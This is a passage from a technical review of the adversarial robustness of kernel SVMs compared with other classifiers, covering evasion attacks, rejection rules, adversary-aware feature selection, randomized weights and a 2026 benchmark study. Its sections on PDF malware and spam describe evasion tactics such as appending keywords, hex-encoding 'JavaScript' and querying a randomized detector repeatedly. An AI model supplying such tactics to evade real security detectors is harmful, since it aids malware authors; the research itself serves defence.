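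This attacker knew about the rejection rule. The attack never aims for the rejection class, and it tries a range of step sizes to escape local minima. But its objective is still the gap between the correct class and the best wrong class, so it can waste effort in the same way as the attack on iCub. An attacker could instead minimise

max(s_y, θ) − max s_j,

where s_y is the correct class's score, θ is the threshold and s_j runs over the wrong classes. This becomes negative only if a wrong class beats both the correct class and the threshold. An attack with this objective might break the defence at smaller budgets.

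The scoring also makes rejection look better than it is. Sotgiu and colleagues count a rejected image as an error if it is unaltered and as a success if an attacker has changed it at all. The SVM wrongly rejects 10% of unaltered images, so a change too small to have any effect would raise accuracy by ten percentage points, because those rejections would then count as successes. A similar switch may partly explain why accuracy with rejection unexpectedly rose on iCub at the smallest budgets. Melis and colleagues suggest instead that slightly altered images immediately land far from the training data. Reporting rejections separately at every budget, as Sotgiu and colleagues also do, makes the results easier to interpret.

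### Combining one-class and two-class SVMs

A one-class SVM can detect unfamiliar inputs, but on its own it tends to raise too many false alarms. Biggio and colleagues cite network intrusion detection, where harmless traffic is sometimes unusual too. A two-class SVM makes better use of known attacks but may label regions with no training data as legitimate. Melis and colleagues mention a 2015 method, "1.5-class" classification, that combines the one-class and two-class approaches.

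In the worked example with γ = 0.5, suppose the system accepts an input only if g is negative and its similarity to the legitimate support vector is at least 0.5. An attacker can no longer evade it by moving far away from all the data. But the smallest change that evades it is still 1.1, because the accepted circle around the legitimate support vector has a radius of 1.18 and reaches across the boundary. Requiring a similarity of 0.8 shrinks the radius to 0.67 and raises the smallest change to 1.43, but the system then flags every legitimate input outside the smaller circle. The one-class part can therefore protect against distant blind spots while flagging few legitimate inputs, but it protects against nearby evasion only if it is strict.

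An attack adapted to such a combination would have to lower the two-class score while also making the sample more similar to legitimate data, much as the mimicry term does. Russu did not run such an attack on the combination of a random forest with one-class SVMs.

### Choosing features with the attacker in mind

Designers often drop features to make a classifier faster, which can make evasion easier even when accuracy is unchanged. Suppose a spam filter gives 100 words a weight of 0.1 each, and an email scores 1. The spammer has to change about ten words to evade the filter. If the designer keeps only 20 words and training gives each a weight of 0.5, two changes are enough.

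Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, include this risk in the selection. Among all sets of m features, they look for the one that maximises

G + λS,

where G is the classifier's accuracy, S is the average size of the smallest change that evades it, and λ sets the balance. Their procedure adds or removes one feature at a time. For each candidate set it trains the classifier, attacks it and computes both terms.

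The attack runs twice, once from the malicious input and once from the nearest legitimate example, and keeps the result closer to the malicious input. The second start helps where plain gradient descent moves in the wrong direction.

Zhang and colleagues first tested a linear SVM on spam, with 500 candidate words and an attacker who could change up to 20. At a 1% false-alarm rate, their method detected significantly more altered spam than ordinary selection of the same number of words, with no significant loss on unaltered email. However, an attacker who knew the selected words but had only a surrogate classifier could still evade the filter almost every time by changing 20 words.

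The second test used a Gaussian SVM to detect PDF malware from 114 keyword counts. The attacker could add up to 50 keywords but not remove any. Adding keywords is easy because the PDF format allows updates that append new objects without rebuilding the file (Maiorca, Biggio and Giacinto, 2019, *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection*). Adversary-aware selection was usually better here too, but few of the differences were statistically significant when the attacker had full access. When the attacker had a surrogate, the improvement was significant for sets of 23, 46 and 68 keywords, unless the attacker could add only about three keywords.

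The method helped mainly by keeping keywords that are more common in malware than in legitimate files. An attacker who can't remove keywords has trouble imitating a file with low counts. A designer could select these keywords directly, without simulating any attacks.

That would save much computation. Reducing 114 keywords to 23 one at a time means testing about 6,300 sets. With five-fold cross-validation, the designer has to train and attack more than 31,000 SVMs, not counting the search for C and γ. Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the evenness of a linear classifier's weights could replace S and require less computation. Across 200 classifiers, evenness had almost no correlation with the number of changes an attacker needed.

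Both tests compare two ways of choosing the same number of features, so they don't show that a smaller set is safer than the full one.

### Features that malware cannot drop

Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, studied PDF detectors built as Gaussian SVMs. Their main attack was EvadeML, an evolutionary search that inserts, deletes and swaps objects in real files and runs the results in a sandbox to check that they are still malicious. They measured robustness as the share of 100 malicious files for which the search failed.

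One comparison supports the warning about smaller feature sets. The detector SL2013 uses 6,087 features and had a robustness of 16%. Its successor, Hidost, merges similar features into 961, partly to resist evasion, but had a robustness of only 2%. Merging also changes what the features measure, so the smaller number of features may not be the only cause of the lower robustness.

Tong and colleagues call a feature "conserved" if changing it alone would break the malicious function. One example is the path in a PDF file to code that runs when the file opens. They found eight conserved features in SL2013, seven in Hidost and four in a version of PDFRate that records only whether each of 135 features is present.

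An SVM that used only the eight conserved features of SL2013 withstood every EvadeML attack. But it was a poor detector, missing 11% of unaltered malware even with a false-alarm rate of 4%, because legitimate files contain such features too. Ordinary statistical selection didn't find the same features. When Tong and colleagues used an ℓ1 penalty to reduce a linear SVM to eight features, only three were conserved, and the SVM was easy to evade.

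The better method keeps all the features and uses the conserved ones to make training attacks more realistic. In this form of adversarial training, the designer repeatedly attacks the detector with simulated feature changes and retrains it, until no new evasive versions appear. The simulated attacker may change any feature except the conserved ones. The table shows how robust each retrained detector was when Tong and colleagues ran EvadeML on it again.

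| Detector | Original | Any feature may change | Conserved features fixed | Retrained on EvadeML itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16% | 62% | 87% | 96% |
| Hidost | 2% | 70% | 100% | 98% |
| PDFRate, present or absent | 100% | 100% | 100% | not needed |

Retraining on EvadeML looks best for SL2013, but it protected poorly against other attacks. MalGAN, which uses a neural network to choose features to add, succeeded every time against most of the detectors retrained on EvadeML, but never against those retrained with conserved features fixed.

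Tong and colleagues also wrote an attack on the conserved features. The PDF format lets a file spell a keyword such as "JavaScript" in hexadecimal codes, which PDFRate's feature extractor failed to recognise. Under this attack, the robustness of an SVM that used only conserved features fell to zero. The SVM that used all the features, and was trained with the conserved ones held fixed, kept a robustness of 98%. However, the attack makes the same substitutions in every file and doesn't respond to the detector, so this result is weaker evidence of robustness against an attacker who combines the substitutions with a search.

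A misleading score is less likely to explain these results than those for narrow kernels on images. SL2013 and Hidost use γ = 0.0025, so two files that differ in 100 features still have a similarity of 0.78, and distant support vectors still influence the search. The method slightly reduced accuracy on unaltered files, mostly at very low false-alarm rates. It requires features that are either present or absent, and a way to test whether altered malware still works.

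### Drawing the classifier at random

A designer can also try to keep the attacker uncertain about the classifier. Training produces a probability distribution over weight vectors, rather than a single vector, and the system draws its weights from this distribution. Alabdulmohsin, Gao and Zhang (2014) used this approach in *Adding Robustness to Support Vector Machines Against Adversarial Reverse Engineering* to defend against attackers who try to reconstruct an SVM.

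Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues (2016), in *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning*, added randomness to the game behind the Nash SVM. The designer chooses a mean and a standard deviation for each weight, and the simulated attacker does the same for each altered example. Training is a search for an equilibrium between the two. In tests on digits, spam and PDF malware, the resulting linear SVMs were more robust than ordinary ones. On spam and PDF files they also beat the Nash SVM, though they detected slightly less unaltered PDF malware than an ordinary SVM.

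The attacker in these tests knew the classifier exactly, so the tests don't measure how much uncertainty helps. The gain must have come from how the game shaped the weights. For spam, Rota Bulò and colleagues attribute the gain to more even weights. They also derive a version for kernel SVMs, but show it only on two-dimensional data, where it encloses the legitimate class more tightly.

An attacker can remove much of the uncertainty from random weights by averaging. If the weights have means μ and standard deviations σ, and the bias has mean μ_b and standard deviation σ_b, the score of an input x has mean μ·x + μ_b and variance Σσₖ²xₖ² + σ_b². If a malicious input has a mean score of 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.2, an attacker who sees its scores from 100 independent draws can estimate the mean with a standard error of 0.02. An attacker who knows the distribution can use the means directly.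 Averaging also works against a kernel SVM with random coefficients, because its average decision function is an ordinary kernel machine with a gradient that the attacker can follow.

Randomness can still force the attacker to make a larger change to evade reliably. With mean weights of (0.8, −0.3, 0.1), the mean score falls by 0.86 for each unit of change. If the score's standard deviation stays at 0.2, a change of 0.70 brings the mean to zero and evades half of the draws, while evading 98% of them takes a change of 1.16.

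But an attacker who can submit the input repeatedly needs only one draw that lets it through. A change of 0.47 leaves the mean score at 0.2, where each draw has a 16% chance of letting the input through. With ten attempts, the attacker has an 82% chance of succeeding at least once, using a smaller change than the fixed average classifier would require. The designer can prevent this by keeping one draw for a long time, but the attacker then faces an ordinary fixed SVM and can query it to build a surrogate.

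## Kernel SVMs compared with other classifiers

A designer could also choose a type of classifier that is harder to evade. In the 2013 experiment on PDF malware, small neural networks seemed safer than kernel SVMs until the researchers added the mimicry term to the attack. More recent comparisons mostly favour kernel machines. In the broadest, a 2026 study, Yadav and colleagues conclude that, without adversarial training, kernel machines are more robust than neural networks. Their results support this more clearly for some other kernel machines than for SVMs.

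### The 2026 experiments

Yadav and colleagues used five image datasets and three tabular ones, but they tested SVMs only on FashionMNIST, KMNIST and QMNIST. On each of these three, they trained ten-class models and two-class models for all 45 pairs of classes. The neural networks were a fully connected network, LeNet-5 (a small convolutional network, which scans images with learned filters) and WideResNet-28-10, a much larger convolutional network. They also trained the fully connected network and LeNet-5 adversarially, with ℓ∞ budgets of 8/255 on FashionMNIST, 16/255 on KMNIST and 24/255 on QMNIST.

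The settings for the SVMs and the fully connected network were chosen by clean accuracy, from 56 combinations for the SVMs and 108 for the network, while LeNet used standard settings. Each model's robust accuracy is the lower of its accuracies under PGD and AutoPGD. An SVM took about 45 seconds to train on FashionMNIST, compared with four minutes for LeNet.

The table gives accuracy in per cent under PGD for the models that had no adversarial training.

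| Classifier | FashionMNIST, no attack | 8/255 | 20/255 | KMNIST, no attack | 8/255 | 20/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian SVM | 89.6 | 50.7 | 8.3 | 93.1 | 83.0 | 49.5 |
| Laplacian SVM | 90.0 | 69.1 | 34.8 | 90.5 | 82.9 | 60.4 |
| Laplacian ridge regression | 90.3 | 66.3 | 30.4 | 92.6 | 86.7 | 69.5 |
| Laplacian logistic regression | 88.2 | 73.0 | 48.2 | 92.3 | 85.1 | 62.6 |
| LeNet | 90.5 | 26.9 | 0.2 | 95.5 | 87.3 | 57.6 |
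| WideResNet | 93.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 98.6 | 95.0 | 30.7 |

On FashionMNIST, both SVMs are clearly more robust than LeNet and nearly as accurate without an attack. Yadav and colleagues report that the fully connected network was less robust than either SVM. Its clean accuracy, about 89.4%, was also slightly lower than theirs.

On KMNIST, by contrast, LeNet beats the Gaussian SVM at every tested budget up to 40/255 and the Laplacian SVM up to 12/255. This is partly because LeNet is more accurate without an attack, but the Gaussian SVM also loses more accuracy between no attack and 8/255, dropping 10 percentage points compared with 8 for LeNet. Yadav and colleagues write that both SVMs outperform LeNet in the ten-class tests, but their figures for KMNIST don't support this.

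Another objection is that LeNet is too small to represent neural networks. They reply that WideResNet loses accuracy even faster as the budget grows, so LeNet's size can't explain the advantage of ridge regression. The same figures support this on FashionMNIST, where WideResNet's accuracy collapses almost immediately. On KMNIST and QMNIST, however, WideResNet is more accurate than both LeNet and Laplacian ridge regression at every tested budget up to 12/255, so a designer who cares about changes of that size would choose WideResNet.

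### Logistic regression and the largest budgets

Kernel logistic regression, not the SVM, produced the most striking result in the study. The table shows robust accuracy on KMNIST with a perturbation budget of 40/255.

| Classifier | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Gaussian logistic regression | 73.4% |
| LeNet, adversarially trained | 28.0% |
| Fully connected network, adversarially trained | 20.1% |
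| Laplacian ridge regression | 13.5% |
| Gaussian ridge regression | 12.5% |
| Laplacian logistic regression | 12.5% |
| Laplacian SVM | 11.4% |
| LeNet | 4.1% |
| Gaussian SVM | 16.2% or 3.9% |

Yadav and colleagues report 16.2% for the Gaussian SVM in their main text but 3.9% in the table that compares PGD with SPSA. If both figures are for the same SVM, the lower one is right, because a less successful attack doesn't undo a more successful one, but they may come from SVMs with different settings. The Gaussian SVM is well ahead of LeNet at 16.2% but practically tied with it at 3.9%, where the gap of 0.2 points is within the margin of error for 10,000 test images.

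Gaussian logistic regression's apparent robustness came with some loss of clean accuracy. On FashionMNIST it classified 87.0% of unaltered images correctly, 3.6 points below LeNet and 2.7 below the Gaussian SVM. On QMNIST it reached 97.5%, compared with 98.9% for LeNet. It was also among the less accurate models on KMNIST. Its robustness is the least certain among the kernel machines, because its length scales fall in a range where gradient descent can mislead the attacker.

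The comparison with adversarially trained networks also depends on the budget. The KMNIST networks were trained to withstand changes of 16/255, so their low accuracy at 40/255, a budget two and a half times as large, doesn't show that adversarial training failed at 16/255. In the ℓ2 norm, Laplacian ridge regression was about as robust as networks adversarially trained with a budget of 1.

### Pairs of classes and single images

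The two-class tests suit SVMs better because each model has a single decision function and no votes to combine. Yadav and colleagues report that both SVMs were generally more robust than the fully connected network and LeNet on these tasks. Some gaps between kernel machines and networks were large. For example, with a budget of 20/255, Gaussian logistic regression was 70.3 points more accurate than the fully connected network at telling T-shirts from bags.

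The single-image comparison used the ratio of the smallest successful change found for Gaussian logistic regression to the smallest found for each other model. For the median image, logistic regression needed a larger change than the adversarially trained networks did on all three datasets, and on KMNIST the change was nearly twice as large.

This comparison included no SVMs, so it isn't evidence that individual images lie further from the boundary of an SVM. Both numbers in the ratio are also upper estimates. If the attack works well on networks but often misses nearby adversarial examples for logistic regression, the ratio will be too high even for the median image.

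### Colour photographs

FashionMNIST, KMNIST and QMNIST contain small greyscale images on plain backgrounds, and kernel machines are nearly as accurate as convolutional networks on them. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets are simple, but say that harder ones are outside the paper's scope and that these are the tasks for which a lightweight kernel machine is a sensible alternative to a network.

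The kernel machines' advantage shrinks on CIFAR-10 photographs. The experiments covered five pairs of classes, including aeroplanes against frogs and dogs against ships, with ridge regression and recursive feature machines. In four of the five, kernel machines beat the fully connected network, but by at most 4 points. LeNet was about as robust as the kernel machines under ℓ2 attacks and more robust under ℓ∞ attacks. These results are hard to reconcile with the paper's summary that kernel machines are consistently more robust than both kinds of network on CIFAR-10.

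*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) covers SVMs with linear, polynomial and Gaussian kernels on a two-class CIFAR-10 task. All except the linear SVM were about 85% accurate and withstood random noise. For every one of them, the average adversarial change was far smaller than the distance between the two classes.

On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, Laplacian ridge regression was only about as robust as the fully connected network, and the best model was a recursive feature machine with a Gaussian kernel.

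### Recursive feature machines

Stretching the input space can make a recursive feature machine more accurate, but it also makes the machine more sensitive in the stretched directions, which an attacker can exploit. In the SVHN experiment, Yadav and colleagues compared a recursive feature machine with the ridge regression it started from, using a length scale of 0.05 for both.

| ℓ∞ budget | Gaussian ridge regression | Recursive feature machine |
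|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.6% | 82.5% |
| 2/255 | 53.9% | 56.6% |
| 4/255 | 46.0% | 36.1% |
| 8/255 | 34.4% | 21.3% |
| 20/255 | 21.3% | 9.8% |
| 40/255 | 15.8% | 2.3% |

Learning features added 20 points of clean accuracy, but the advantage was gone by 4/255. However, some of the starting model's remaining 15.8% accuracy at 40/255 may come from failed attacks. Its length scale of 0.05 corresponds to γ = 200, so if the 3,072 colour values of two SVHN images typically differ by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, their similarity is only about 2 × 10⁻²⁷. Only the very nearest training images then affect the gradient, which is when descent is least reliable, and the SPSA checks didn't include SVHN. Stretching the input space also changes the kernel's effective width, so PGD may simply work better on the recursive feature machine.

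Ridge regression was more robust than recursive feature machines on KMNIST and QMNIST across budgets and norms, and the two were close on FashionMNIST. More rounds of feature learning generally lowered the robust accuracy of Laplacian recursive feature machines, but these machines were still more robust than the fully connected network on almost all pairs of classes. Their clean accuracy was close to LeNet's, and Yadav and colleagues recommend them for simple datasets.

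### Tabular data

On tabular data, Yadav and colleagues used CaFA, the attack that makes altered records satisfy rules mined from the data. The table shows percentage accuracy before the attack and after its final stage.

| Dataset | Classifier | No attack | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.075 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Fully connected network | 94.8 | 42.0 | 38.1 | 31.5 |
| Phishing | Ridge regression | 92.6 | 31.1 | 36.8 | 32.2 |
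| Phishing | Recursive feature machine | 95.2 | 63.5 | 56.4 | 41.8 |
| Bank marketing | Fully connected network | 87.8 | 84.3 | 80.8 | 64.6 |
| Bank marketing | Ridge regression | 89.7 | 85.7 | 85.6 | 85.9 |
| Bank marketing | Recursive feature machine | 89.7 | 75.0 | 66.2 | 70.8 |
| Census | Fully connected network | 84.3 | 64.2 | 61.3 | 60.0 |
| Census | Ridge regression | 72.4 | 51.2 | 45.4 | 40.0 |
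| Census | Recursive feature machine | 80.8 | 38.0 | 33.7 | 30.4 |

They conclude that kernel machines are more robust on the phishing and bank data and that the network is more robust on the census data, and they plan to investigate why. But on the phishing and bank data, only one of the two kernel machines beats the network at all three budgets, and it is a different one on each dataset.

Some of the figures also rise as the budget grows, which true robust accuracy can't do. They probably rise because each figure covers only the records that satisfied the rules after that attack, so each describes a different set of records. Class sizes also affect the scores. In the full bank dataset, about 88% of customers turned down the bank's offer, so a model that always predicts a refusal would score 88% whatever the attacker did. This may partly explain ridge regression's steady 86%. On the census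 data, always predicting the lower income bracket would be right about 76% of the time, more often than ridge regression was. Unless the test data had a different balance, ridge regression was a poor model for the census data even before any attack.

### Boosted trees and exact attacks

For tabular data, the most important alternatives to kernel SVMs are ensembles of decision trees, which Yadav and colleagues leave to future work. In an older paper, *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015) compared tree ensembles with a Gaussian SVM, but on images. They trained seven types of classifier to tell a handwritten "2" from a "6", choosing the settings with the lowest error on the test set. For each classifier, they then looked for the smallest change that would fool it on each of 100 test images that all seven had classified correctly.

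The Gaussian SVM, with γ = 0.04 and C = 1, seemed the hardest to evade. Random forests and boosted trees (in which each tree is trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones) were the easiest. This held whether the change to an image was measured by the number of altered pixels or by the ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm. All three types of classifier had error rates of 0.25% or less on unaltered images, so the difference in robustness could not be predicted from their accuracy.

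The attacks were not equally strong, however. For the trees, Kantchelian and colleagues turned evasion into a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables can only be 0 or 1:

1. One variable records whether each threshold test in the trees, such as "pixel 300 is below 0.5", is true.
2. Further variables record which leaf of each tree the image reaches, and constraints keep them consistent with the threshold tests.
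3. The values of those leaves must add up to a score with the opposite sign.
4. Subject to these constraints, the solver minimises the size of the change.

The solution is the true minimum. The attacks on the SVM and a small neural network used projected gradient descent, or changed one pixel at a time when the measure was the number of pixels changed. These attacks give only upper estimates of the minimum, and the SVM's γ of 0.04 lies in the range where Han and Rubinstein later saw plain gradient descent begin to fail on MNIST digits. The SVM was probably more robust than the trees, which tiny changes could fool, but it is less certain that it was more robust than the other classifiers.

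Kantchelian and colleagues also showed that measured robustness depends on the norm. They retrained the boosted trees on more than 11 million adversarial images, each with up to 28 altered pixels. An attacker then had to alter more pixels to fool the trees than to fool the SVM. Measured by the other three norms, the retrained trees became even easier to evade.

### Why studies disagree

In the thesis *Adversarial Examples in Simpler Settings*, Wang (2021) concluded that kernel classifiers and neural networks are "non-robust in similar ways". Yadav and colleagues, who regard the thesis as the closest work to theirs, found by contrast that kernel machines are robust "with proper tuning". They report that the SVMs in Wang's thesis had linear and Gaussian kernels.

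The two conclusions are partly compatible. On FashionMNIST, the Gaussian SVM loses 39 points of accuracy to a change of 8/255 and is worse than guessing at 20/255, so someone who wants a dependable classifier would call it non-robust. But it is almost twice as accurate as LeNet at 8/255, which would make it relatively robust in a comparison with networks. The choice of kernel widens the gap between the studies, because the best SVM result on FashionMNIST comes from the Laplacian kernel.

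Tuning may matter as much. Wang found evidence that clean and robust accuracy are more likely than not to be misaligned, and concluded that a designer has to aim for robustness explicitly, through either the training objective or the type of model. The 2026 study chose every model by clean accuracy, so each result describes one point on a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, and choosing models by a different rule could change their ranking.

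Experiments in which the best possible classifier is known avoid some of these difficulties. *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples* (2020) fitted statistical models to images of faces and digits, then generated new images from those models so that the best possible classifier could be calculated. Even when that classifier was robust, standard training of a convolutional network consistently produced a vulnerable one. Gaussian SVMs trained on the same images were consistently robust. This supports the idea that the networks' vulnerability comes from how they learn and not only from the data, though generated images are simpler than real ones.

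### Attacks designed for networks

Yadav and colleagues expect attacks tuned for neural networks to work on kernel machines too, and when they checked with SPSA, they found gradient masking only in Laplacian random features. However, they ran PGD, AutoPGD and SPSA with the cross-entropy loss, which can make attacks less efficient when a model's scores are very small or very large.

Kernel ridge regression usually learns to give the correct class a score of 1 and the others 0. Suppose the correct class scores 1, the runner-up 0.8 and the other eight classes 0. An attack that maximizes cross-entropy weights each wrong class by the exponential of its score, so the runner-up gets only 2.2 times as much weight as each of the other eight. Together, those eight get about 78% of the weight on wrong classes. If all the scores were ten times as large, as they often are in neural networks, the runner-up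 would get more than 99%.

Very large scores cause the opposite problem, known as saturation. Once the correct class's score leads by more than about 17, single-precision arithmetic rounds its probability to exactly 1, and the part of the gradient that would lower that score becomes zero. A model trained with the logistic loss can reach such scores because that loss keeps decreasing as the lead grows.

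AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks for networks, addresses this by adding a version of AutoPGD whose loss doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, along with a minimum-norm attack and the Square attack. Yadav and colleagues ran only the cross-entropy version of AutoPGD. The full set would be a better test, particularly of Gaussian logistic regression.

PGD needs a smooth score for each of the ten classes, but the ten-class SVMs use one-vs-one voting, and votes have no useful gradient. Yadav and colleagues don't explain how they obtained smooth scores from the 45 pairwise SVMs. Scikit-learn, which they used to train the SVMs, can add a small tie-breaking term to each class's votes. This term is based on the sum of the class's pairwise scores and is the only part of the total that has a gradient.

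An attack on the summed pairwise scores may focus on the wrong pair of classes. Suppose class A leads class B by 0.2 and class C by 3, and B beats C. The attacker only has to reverse the comparison between A and B. But lowering A's total reduces both leads, and if the score against C has the steeper slope, most of the change will go into a comparison that A is still likely to win. Attacking each pairwise SVM in turn would avoid this. PGD did eventually fool both SVMs on nearly every image, so it must have had a usable gradient, but it may have needed larger changes than necessary. If so, the ten-class results overstate the SVMs' robustness, and the two-class results are more trustworthy.

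### The missing theory

Yadav and colleagues offer no theoretical guarantee that kernel machines are more robust than networks, which they list as a limitation of their study. *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* provides the closest general result, proving that as the training set grows, nearest-neighbour and kernel classifiers become accurate and as robust as possible if the classes are well separated. Those kernel classifiers take a similarity-weighted vote of all the training examples, whereas an SVM learns its weights. The proof also doesn't establish how much data is enough.

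Theory gives a reason to doubt that every kernel machine is robust. A kernel machine that uses the neural tangent kernel behaves like a very wide neural network. *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?* shows that adversarial examples computed from this kernel, without training a network, also fool real networks. The kernel machine and the network therefore share weaknesses, so the robustness of a Laplacian SVM must come partly from its particular kernel.

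The training loss also affects robustness, but no loss is best on every dataset. *On the Equivalence between Neural Network and Support Vector Machine* (2021) links infinitely wide networks to SVMs and reports that networks equivalent to SVMs are more robust than those equivalent to kernel regression. In the 2026 results, the Laplacian SVM is more robust than Laplacian ridge regression on FashionMNIST at budgets from 4/255 to 40/255, but less robust on KMNIST at every budget up to 40/255.
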